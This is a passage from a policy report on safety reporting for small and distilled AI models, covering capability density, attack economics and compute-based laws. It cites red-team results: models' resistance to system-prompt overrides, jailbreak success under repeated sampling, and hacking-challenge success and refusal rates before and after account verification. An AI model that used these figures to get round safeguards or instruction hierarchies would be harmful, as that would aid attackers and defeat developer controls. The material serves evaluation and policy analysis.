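| Resisting users who try to override the system prompt | 0.780 | 0.639 |
| Keeping to a developer's ban on a phrase | 0.909 | 0.661 |
| Hallucination rate on SimpleQA | 0.782 | 0.914 |

Relying on the larger model was reasonable for biology, because the tests depend heavily on knowledge and gpt-oss-20b has much less of it. It was less justified for hacking and AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss-20b scored within two points of gpt-oss-120b at fixing software. gpt-oss-20b was still very likely below High, given how far gpt-oss-120b was from completing a simulated attack. But OpenAI had already built the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, and building one of gpt-oss-20b would have let it measure the smaller model's hacking ability, rather than infer it, before an irreversible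 release.

The behavior results support publishing separate scores for the small model. If OpenAI had published only the larger model's scores, a business would have greatly overestimated how well gpt-oss-20b follows its instructions when users try to override them. The small model can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, where there may be no other safeguards.

### GLM-5.3-Flash: small-model weights before the flagship's

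Z.ai, the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu, launched its flagship GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 but held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that Z.ai planned to release them two weeks later, after more safety evaluation. Z.ai wrote on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" and that the model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws.

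Z.ai released the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash with its weights on August 26. The flagship's weights followed on the evening of August 28, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3-Flash* reports that Flash has a newly trained base model, rather than a compressed copy of the flagship's, with 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active at a time. 钛媒体's *智谱上线并开源GLM-5.3-Flash* reports that Flash scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' general index, against the flagship's 60, at a tenth of the price. The shared name is therefore little evidence that the flagship's safety evaluation applies to Flash, and the similar scores suggest that Flash needed its own.

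Flash may be much worse at hacking than the flagship despite its similar general score, as Haiku 5.5 was compared with Sonnet 5.5. Z.ai attributed the flagship's hacking ability to post-training, and it may have trained Flash differently. But if Flash is nearly as good at hacking, publishing its weights early defeated much of the purpose of the delay. Results for Flash on the same exploitation tests would have shown which was true.

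The terms of use also differ. Companies with over $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. Z.ai's page for the small model, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists the MIT license, which has no such condition. Looser terms are easy to justify for a weaker model, but that justification must rest on tests of that model.

### Who should document an open-weight student?

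Z.ai and OpenAI were each responsible for its whole model family, but responsibility for R1's students is harder to assign. For the 8B Llama student, Meta made the starting model, and DeepSeek made the teacher and did the distillation. Other companies then host the result. NVIDIA, for example, offers it on its own platform and refers readers to DeepSeek's model card and Meta's license.

NVIDIA also lists the starting model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. DeepSeek's paper names the version without instruction training, as does *DeepSeek-R1*, Novita AI's copy of DeepSeek's model card. The starting model determines whether the student began with Meta's safety training. A business that relied on NVIDIA's page could wrongly conclude that Meta's safety results were relevant.

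The organization that distills a model should write its safety report. It made the last change to the weights, and only it knows exactly what was in the training data. Meta can't test every model that others build from Llama. The teacher's developer often can't test the student either, because it may not know the student exists. DeepSeek's license explicitly lets anyone use R1 to train other models. DeepSeek developed R1 and also did the distillation for these models, so it was clearly responsible for reporting on their safety.

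Such a report could be short. It should name the exact teacher and starting model, state whether the training data included refusals, and compare the student's behavior with that of both models. Google's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash revealed regressions, which shows that even a few such numbers can be useful. If the teacher is near a danger threshold, the distiller should also test the student for dangerous capabilities.

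Hosts also have a duty, though a smaller one. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* states that NVIDIA did not develop the model and links to Z.ai's card. This is fine if the developer's card has safety results, but if it has none, the host is the last company that can run basic tests before customers start using the model, or at least warn them that it found no results.

Buyers of a model increasingly have other reasons to know which models it was built from. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted the use of DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, noted that it was unclear whether the order covers models fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on their outputs. Their example was NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which have relied heavily on DeepSeek models in training. Either way, agencies can follow the order only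 if developers disclose which teacher models they used.

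## Capability density: how well size predicts capability

Every reliance argument depends on premise 2, that the small variant is no more capable than its reference model. On general tests, this is usually true when one developer releases both models in the same generation. It is much less reliable when the larger model is even a few months older, because developers keep getting more capability out of the same number of parameters. Researchers call a model's capability relative to its parameter count its capability density.

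### How to calculate density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured density by working out how large a standard model would have to be to match a given model's test scores. They call the standard models "reference models", but I'll use "baseline models" here because these have nothing to do with safety assessments. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train six small baseline models, with about 5 million to 800 million parameters, on the same data. Fit a curve that predicts their loss, *L*, from the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*: L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β). The loss is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability.
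2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts the loss into a test score: S = c / (1 + exp(−γ(L − m))) + d. Very small models score no better than chance on most tests, so this step also uses larger, well-trained models.
3. Run both curves backwards. The target model's score gives a loss, and the loss gives the number of parameters, N̂, that a baseline model trained on one trillion tokens would need.
4. Divide by the target model's actual size: ρ = N̂/N.

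If a baseline model would need 16 billion parameters to match an 8-billion-parameter model, the smaller model has a density of 16/8 = 2.

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, logic, math and programming. Llama-1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the densest models reached about 3. The researchers fitted the highest density at each date with ln(ρ_max) = At + B, where *t* is time in days, and found that *A* was about 0.0073. The maximum density therefore doubled every ln(2)/0.0073 ≈ 95 days. They named this trend the densing law.

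The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, it covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months. Newer work, including *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), still cites the original estimate of 3.3 months.

A small model matches a larger one when its advantage in density equals its disadvantage in size:

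ρ(small) / ρ(large) = N(large) / N(small)

If density doubles every 3.5 months, the best small models should match a larger one after 3.5 × log₂(N(large)/N(small)) months. That is 3.5 months for a model half the size, 7 months for one a quarter the size and about a year for one a tenth the size.

The same equation supports premise 2 for many models made by shrinking a flagship. Xiao and colleagues compared five pruned or distilled models with their larger parents, and four had a lower density than the parent. A model that is both smaller and less dense than its parent has to score lower on these tests. The fifth, Google's Gemma-2-9B, would have needed three times the density of its 27-billion-parameter parent to match it.

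However, the study covered only base models, which have had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Small commercial variants have usually had both, which can add a lot of ability without adding parameters.

### What falling prices show

Developers rarely publish parameter counts for commercial models, so most of the recent evidence is about price. In the Epoch AI study *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of math, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on math and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles.

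In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, fell from $0.30 a question with an earlier model to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in under 18 months. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3 but give o3-mini's release date. If they meant o3-mini, both models are small variants, and the example shows how quickly small models improved, not how quickly one overtook a flagship.

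Other methods give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices only about halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Roodman and Bye tracked only the cheapest model that reached each score, which probably explains much of the difference.

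Prices can also fall without any change in density. OpenAI cut the prices of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by half or more, and credited improvements in inference and caching (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, and suggested that companies can briefly charge a premium. The price data therefore fit the densing law but can't confirm its rate.

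### Small variants against earlier flagships

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper counterpart to GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave Sol an overall score of 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's flagship when it came out on September 3, so a cheaper model matched its score two and a half months later.

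The table compares this lag with the lags of other small or mid-priced models in this report. The last column gives the lag the densing law would predict if price per token were proportional to size, which is only roughly true.

| Cheaper model | Earlier, larger model | Actual lag in months | Price relative to larger model | Predicted lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | o1 | 2 | 7% | 13 |
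| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o | 11 | 16% | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 33% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | not compared | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.5 | at least 2 | 50% | 3.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 | 20% | 8 |

"Matched" means different things in different rows. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash beat their older counterparts on most published tests, while Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol tied with theirs on a general index. Haiku 4.5 matched Sonnet 4, which was not a flagship, but it also came within a point of the flagship Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index. The table includes only cases where a developer or tester reported a match, so the typical lag is probably longer.

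The prediction is about right for GPT-4.1 mini and Haiku 4.5 but much too long for o3-mini and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI distilled o3-mini from o3, a stronger model than o1 that was not yet generally available, and the formula doesn't account for this advantage. A small variant can catch up with the public flagship quickly if its developer already has a better model to train it with.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

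These lags are short enough to undermine a reliance argument that uses an old flagship. Google relied on the five-month-old Gemini 3.1 Pro when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash, which beat that model on every benchmark Google published. Once a flagship is a few months old, a developer relying on it should have to show that it is still the stronger model.

### Small variants against their own generation

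Small variants usually trail the flagship released alongside them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, scored 59 on the general Artificial Analysis index and Terra scored 55. On a separate index of coding agents, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Sol 80, Terra 77 and Luna 75. GPT-6.2 Sol trails GPT-6.2 Astra by five points on the general index.

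The gap can be much larger. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36 on the general index, compared with 59 for Opus 5.5. The gap can also nearly disappear. Artificial Analysis gave the full-size GPT-4.1 and its mini version the same score.

Small variants sometimes score higher than their flagship on a single test. Gemini 3 Flash did so at fixing software and Terra did so in biology, but both leads were small enough to be due to chance.

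### Contaminated and saturated benchmarks

All these comparisons depend on benchmarks, and a model can score well on one because its training data included similar questions. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models partly for this reason, but they acknowledged that developers also put such material into the earlier stages of training. Some of the apparent growth in density may therefore come from training on questions like those in the benchmarks.

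When Zhu removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models barely changed, with an agreement of 0.998. But the measured rate of price decline, originally 0.73 log points a year, changed by 0.49. Contamination thus affected the apparent gaps between models much more than their order.

This supports premise 2 fairly well, since that premise needs only the order of the models' capabilities. It is less helpful to a developer arguing that a small variant is far below a danger threshold, because that argument depends on the distance from the threshold.

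Saturation can also make a small variant look closer to its flagship than it is, because a test can't show which of two models is better when both get nearly every question right. Testers respond by making their tests harder, which can lower a model's score even though the model hasn't changed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index in July. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 53 on the revised index, six points more than Sol, which puts Sol at 47. Comparing a small variant's score on the revised index with a flagship's score on the old one would therefore be misleading.

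### Factual knowledge and long tasks

A small model may learn to reason as well as a large one and still know fewer facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) argues that skills such as reasoning can be compressed into fewer parameters, but arbitrary facts, such as the year someone founded an obscure museum, can't. Earlier research suggests that a model can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At two bits, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold at most 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Better training can bring a model closer to that limit but not past it.

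Li tested this with 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Among 93 open models of known size, size alone explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Li also looked for a trend over time in 100 models with known release dates. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy should have risen by 0.0129 a month. The estimated rise was 0.0013 a month, too small to distinguish from zero.

The study probably overstates how closely knowledge follows size. Li dropped questions that a less capable model in the calibration set answered correctly and a more capable one got wrong, which favors questions that larger models do better on. But OpenAI's results also suggest that larger models know more. GPT-5's mini version answered fewer than half as many short factual questions correctly as the full-size model, and the smaller gpt-oss model fell much further behind the larger one on science and health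 questions than on fixing software.

Size does not completely determine recall, though. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, at the same basic price. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the new model's accuracy on a test of factual knowledge was eight points higher. OpenAI may have changed the model's size, or later training may have helped it use what it had already learned. Web search also makes recall less necessary.

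Small models can also fall behind on long tasks, where minor errors add up. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%. If a task has 100 steps and neither model can recover from an error, the first will finish 37% of the time and the second 13%. The two would score nearly the same on a test of short questions.

The evidence for this is mixed. Luna was only five points behind Sol on the coding-agent index, which uses longer tasks. But Haiku 5.5 was far behind Sonnet 5.5 on multi-stage hacking challenges.

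GPT-6.2 Sol is another example of how an overall score can hide a weakness. It matches GPT-6 Astra overall but trails it by about five points on the coding-agent index, assuming the index didn't change between measurements. At maximum effort, GPT-6.1 Sol was two points behind GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. Much of that three-point drop came from questions about existing code, where GPT-6.2 Sol more often left out important facts.

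### Unknown sizes and partly active models

Nobody outside the companies can calculate the density of Luna, Haiku or Flash, because the formula needs a parameter count. Li estimated the sizes of closed models from how many factual questions they answer correctly, but the true size could be about three times larger or smaller than the estimate. If a model's estimated density is 2, its true density could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 6. At the rate of the densing law, a threefold error in either direction equals about five and a half months of progress. Estimates based on price and speed can also be wrong by a factor of two or more.

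Density is also ambiguous for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters in total and 18 billion active. If its scores matched those of a 160-billion-parameter baseline model, its density would be 0.5 by total size and about 9 by active size. Both numbers would be correct, but they are useful for different purposes, because the active parameters largely determine how much computation each token takes, while the total determines how much memory the model needs.

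For safety, total size may matter more than active size. Li found that total size explained 67% of the variation in these models' knowledge, compared with 41% for active size. A model can therefore be cheap to run and still have the knowledge of a large one, so a low price is weak evidence that a model has little knowledge of biology, for example.

### Thinking time

A reasoning model usually scores higher when it reasons for longer, and developers let customers choose how much reasoning it does. Comparing two models therefore means comparing them at particular settings.

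Artificial Analysis found that the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol scored two points below the flagship GPT-6 Astra on the coding-agent index at its "max" setting, but one point above it at "xhigh". Because the higher setting gave the lower score, a tester can't assume that the maximum setting shows a model's full ability.

Extra thinking can also bring a smaller model's score close to a larger one's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored within two points of the larger Opus 5.5 on the general index, but it used more output tokens per task than any other model Artificial Analysis had measured. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) shows that for every setting of the mid-priced Terra, some setting of Luna or Sol scored higher at no extra cost or scored the same for less.

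The densing law doesn't account for this, because it counts parameters and not the computation a model uses to answer. Xiao and colleagues suggested that a future version divide the computation a baseline model would need by the computation the target model used. This would measure efficiency more fairly, but a safety tester needs to know the most a model can do. For premise 2, a developer should test the small variant at several high settings and use its best result in each area.

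### Do general scores predict dangerous ones?

General benchmarks are good at detecting large differences in capability. Haiku 5.5 scored about 20 points below Sonnet 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index and was also far behind at hacking. The two scored fairly close together on a test of office work, which made that test a worse guide to the hacking gap than the broad index. The GPT-5.6 models ranked in the same order at hacking as at coding.

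Near-ties in general ability are much less informative. Three of the small models above had nearly the same general ability as an older model, but at hacking, o3-mini was better than o1, Haiku 4.5 was worse than Sonnet 4, and Terra was about equal to GPT-5.5.

Li's distinction between skills and facts suggests that small models should catch up in hacking before they catch up in biology. The gpt-oss models' general scores fit this idea, but Haiku 4.5's results do not, because it was close to Sonnet 4 on most biology tests and well behind at hacking. Many biology tests also require reasoning, and hacking often requires long sequences of steps, so neither area depends on just one kind of ability. The idea is useful for choosing which tests to run first, but it is too uncertain to justify skipping any.

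This affects Google DeepMind's lighter check, which uses general benchmark scores but doesn't always include automated tests for dangerous capabilities. The general scores are probably enough to identify a small variant that is far weaker than a recently tested flagship. If the two models score within a few points of each other, or the flagship is several months old, the automated tests should be mandatory.

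## Low price and wide reach as reasons for a report

Even a small variant that is clearly less capable than its flagship could do more harm in total, because people can afford to use it much more. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 80 times the price of GPT-6 Luna. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore make many more attempts at a task with Luna, and OpenAI can afford to offer it to free users.

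### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because it fails overall only if it fails every time. Suppose an attacker has $10. A strong model that costs $10 per try and succeeds 30% of the time gives the attacker a 30% chance. A weaker model that costs $0.50 per try and succeeds 8% of the time gives the attacker 20 tries and a chance of 1 − 0.92^20, or about 81%. The weaker model would need a success rate of only 1.8% per try to match the strong one.

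This calculation assumes that the attacker can recognize a success, that the tries are independent, and that *p* is above zero.

Researchers have found large gains when these conditions roughly hold. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models try to fix real software problems and checked the fixes with automatic tests. With five tries per problem, a cheap DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total. With one try per problem, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The DeepSeek model solved 56% when given 250 tries per problem.

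The gains are usually smaller than the formula suggests if *p* is a benchmark average. Suppose a model succeeds 16% of the time on half the tasks in a benchmark and never on the rest. Its average is 8%, but with 20 tries per task it will solve only about 48% of the tasks, not the 81% the formula predicts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in math problems and jailbreaks. Each task followed the formula, but the average rose more slowly because a few tasks had a very low success rate.

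Some small models fail at certain tasks even when their low price allows many tries. Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 tries at each. On the same problems, a larger Llama model was nearly always better value than a smaller one.

A more recent example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their hacking safeguards off, the two Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Twenty cheap runs of Sol would probably have been less useful than one run of Astra.

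A few failures don't prove that *p* is zero, though. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This matters most for a cheap model, because an attacker can afford far more than ten tries.

When a model gets many tries at a problem, the hardest part is often recognizing a success. Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model math problems, and the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 tries to 98.4% with 10,000. But the best methods for picking an answer without knowing which was correct improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that if the checking is imperfect, no number of tries lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one, and that the best number of tries was often below ten.

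A low price lets people make many attempts, which is a bigger concern for hacking than for biology. An attacker usually knows right away whether a break-in worked, while someone following bad laboratory advice may lose weeks and expensive materials before finding out. A low price is therefore a good reason to test a small variant's hacking ability, but a weaker reason to repeat all the biology tests.

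### Dangerous capability per dollar

Developers usually report the share of challenges a model solved, not what the solutions cost. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured both. They ran models three times on each of 39 hacking challenges, with a spending limit of $2.10 per run for the models in this table:

| Model | Success rate | Runs refused, of 117 | Cost per challenge solved |
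|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | $1.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | $1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | $1.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | $0.42 |

Luna is much cheaper per token than GPT-5.5, but a run cost about 35 cents with either model. GPT-5.5 succeeded more often, so it was better value. The price per token can therefore be a poor guide to the cost of an attack. Sol's low cost per solution is misleading, because its refused runs cost almost nothing and it solved very little.

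The refusals mattered more than the prices. On an ordinary account, Luna was far more useful for these challenges than the flagship, Sol, which refused nearly all of them. Someone who knew only that Luna was less capable would have expected the opposite.

Models that solve the same tasks can differ greatly in cost. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In another, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

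Yet Kassianik and colleagues put V4-Pro at $3.78 per challenge solved, more than for Opus 4.8. They used a lower spending limit for V4-Pro, averaged the prices of several hosting companies and included the cost of failed runs. UK AISI used DeepSeek's own prices and counted only tasks that the model solved reliably. UK AISI's figure probably understates the cost of attacking a difficult target, because an attacker also pays for failed attempts.

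The software around the model can matter just as much. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) describes an experiment in which V4-Pro searched for software flaws in ten tasks. The model succeeded on all ten for $8.58 with one agent program and on five for $49.34 with another, an elevenfold difference in cost per success.

A low price also lets an attacker pay for longer runs. UK AISI tested seven models on simulated networks and found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. The operator needed no particular skill to use the extra tokens. But better models made a bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of a 32-step attack, and Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. If small variants follow the same pattern, a tenfold price advantage makes up for only a modest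 gap in ability on long attacks.

The flagship can even be the cheapest way to do the hardest tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Capability per dollar is therefore a useful addition to a safety report but a bad replacement for a capability threshold. A developer could publish each model's success rate at several budgets, such as $1, $10 and $100, and name the agent software it used. If the small variant beats the flagship at any of these budgets, premise 2 of the reliance argument (that the small variant is no more capable) is false for an attacker with that budget.

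### Everyday harms and the number of users

For everyday harms, multiplying the error rate by the number of answers is often enough to compare two models. Suppose a flagship model makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 medical answers, and a small variant in 2 of every 1,000. If the small variant answers 50 times as many medical questions, it makes 100 times as many serious mistakes.

Whether that is bad overall depends on what people would have used instead. If the small variant replaces a less accurate model, the total number of mistakes may fall, as it probably did when OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the free default. The most useful comparison for everyday harms is therefore with the model it replaces, not the flagship.

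Developers rarely publish how their traffic divides among models, so outsiders have to rely on what companies say each model is for. OpenAI calls the cheaper Sol its "go-to model for everyday work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and recommends Astra for the hardest projects. Franzen reports that OpenAI presents Luna as the high-volume option for jobs such as summarizing documents and extracting data. Even a rough count of each model's daily replies would make safety scores much easier to interpret.

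Small variants also do work that people don't see. A large model can divide a job among subagents, which are other models or copies of itself. Latent.Space (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra could direct and evaluate subagents, including some that ran other models. This is one team's early experience, and it doesn't show how often the subagents were small variants. But Franzen notes that the cost of running agents increasingly depends on how many model calls they make and whether every step needs a frontier model, which gives businesses a strong reason to use small ones.

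Small differences in reliability add up over many calls. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Luna resisted 99.79% of attempts to override a developer's instructions, and GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99%. At those rates, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 19% for Luna and 1% for Sol.

The same arithmetic explains why ordinary tests miss rare failures. If a model does something harmful once in a million replies, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A billion replies would include about 1,000 cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from a small test:

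1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability that the model responds with the harmful behavior, even if it usually doesn't.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a line that relates these probabilities, on a transformed scale, to how rare such risky prompts are.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. A developer could use it to set a stricter standard for a model that will write a billion replies than for one that will write a million.

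Emotional reliance is harder to count because the harm may build up over weeks of conversation. A teenager who hears once that a chatbot is a good substitute for friends may ignore it, but is less likely to if they hear it every evening. The decline in GPT-6 Luna's under-18 results therefore matters more than the same decline would in an expensive model that few teenagers use. A test of single replies can detect the problem, but to measure its effect, a developer would need to study long conversations and report how many minors use the model.

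### Do misusers choose cheap models?

The best recent evidence comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* in November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers."

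According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but the tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This supports the idea that a model can increase total harm even if its capabilities are far below the most dangerous level. The agency also reported that the attacks were easy to detect and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A defender who notices the first attempt can block the next 19, so the simple formula overstates what an attacker gains by repeating attempts against a well-monitored network.

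The statement is weaker evidence about small variants such as Luna, Haiku and Flash. An open model can be cheap without being small, and its main attraction may be that nobody can monitor or ban the user. Illegal resellers may also offer stolen or discounted access to flagship models. The evidence shows that attackers value low cost and weak controls, but not that they prefer the cheapest models from large closed developers.

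Cheap open models are also catching up. UK AISI found that the best ones it tested were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. A developer can't undo the release of an open-weight model, so the report has to come before it.

### The costs and benefits of documenting every variant

Cheap models also help defenders, students and small businesses. UK AISI points out that organizations can run open models privately, adapt them and rely on them not to change. Kassianik and colleagues also tested models on 31 questions about past security incidents. Luna earned 83.7% of the points, slightly more than GPT-5.5 at its standard setting, and cost about half as much per point.

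But extra spending may help attackers more than defenders. In the same study, raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased its hacking success rate from 76% to 86%. Raising its limit on the defensive questions from $2.10 to $4.20 improved its score by less than one point. These results cover only one model on two tests, and the defensive questions are old and public, so some models may have seen the answers in training.

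If the tests are affordable, a requirement to publish a few pages of results is much easier to justify than one that would delay cheap models by months and could do more harm than good.

Automated tests are usually cheap to run. Luna's 117 hacking runs cost about $41, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* puts the cost of running its whole general index on that flagship at $3,013. Building a test costs far more than running it. Constantin reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, while GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost roughly $2,000 at the median price. Once a test has been built for the flagship, running it on Luna as well adds little to the total cost.

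A shared family report lets the developer describe each test once and add a column of results for each model. Human trials are still expensive, because every additional model needs more experts or participants. Developers can reasonably reserve these trials for the flagship and for small variants whose automated results are surprising or close to a threshold.

Frequent reports could also become a formality. A developer that must publish a document for every release can copy the last one and change the name, and readers may stop checking. Google's Flash cards already contain little new information because they mostly refer to earlier cards. A family report reduces the number of documents, but it can be just as uninformative if all the results are for the flagship. It needs separate results for each model, including results that got worse, and an update whenever the developer adds a variant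 or makes an existing one the default for free users.

Another objection is that account controls matter more than documents about models. Kassianik and colleagues found that Sol's success rate on the hacking challenges rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after OpenAI verified their account. They caution that other things may have changed between the runs, but the difference is so large that access controls probably explain much of it. For a flagship with strict safeguards, who can use the model may matter more than a small difference in capability.

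This argument has limits for small variants. In the same experiment, Luna solved 79.5% of the challenges before verification and 72.6% afterward, so the account check did little to restrict what it would do. OpenAI may have decided that these practice challenges were harmless enough to allow on Luna. Account controls are also useless against someone running downloaded weights, less effective when resellers hide the real user, and mostly irrelevant to ordinary mistakes. A family report could list which safeguards apply to each model and how much each model will do for an unverified user.

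## How laws based on training compute treat small models

OpenAI gives GPT-6 Luna to everyone on ChatGPT's free plan, but the number of users usually has little effect on whether the law requires a safety report for a model. The European Union's AI Act and the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Small models take less compute to train, so these laws may not cover them even when they are capable or very widely used.

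### How to estimate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a standard estimate for a model that uses all its parameters for every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the operations needed per parameter for each training token, which are about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

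For a model with 20 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

6 × (20 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 18% of the EU's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 1.8% of the three states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The developer would have to train the model on about 83 trillion tokens to reach even the EU threshold.

For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the active ones. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.3-Flash on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP using all 320 billion parameters but only 1.6 × 10^24 using the 18 billion active ones. The lower figure is closer to the number of operations performed, so a model can hold a great deal of knowledge and still be far below the threshold.

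Developers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' top speed and the average share of that speed the chips reached. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true value. Outsiders usually have neither parameter counts nor chip records for Luna, Haiku or Flash, so they can't tell which thresholds these models pass. Some small variants may well be above 10^25 operations, especially after a lot of reinforcement learning.

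Training compute is only a rough guide to ability, particularly for distilled models. A distilled model gets part of its ability from a teacher model that may have taken over a hundred times as much compute to train. Whether a law covers the distilled model can therefore depend on how much of the teacher's compute counts toward the distilled model's total.

### What counts toward the EU threshold

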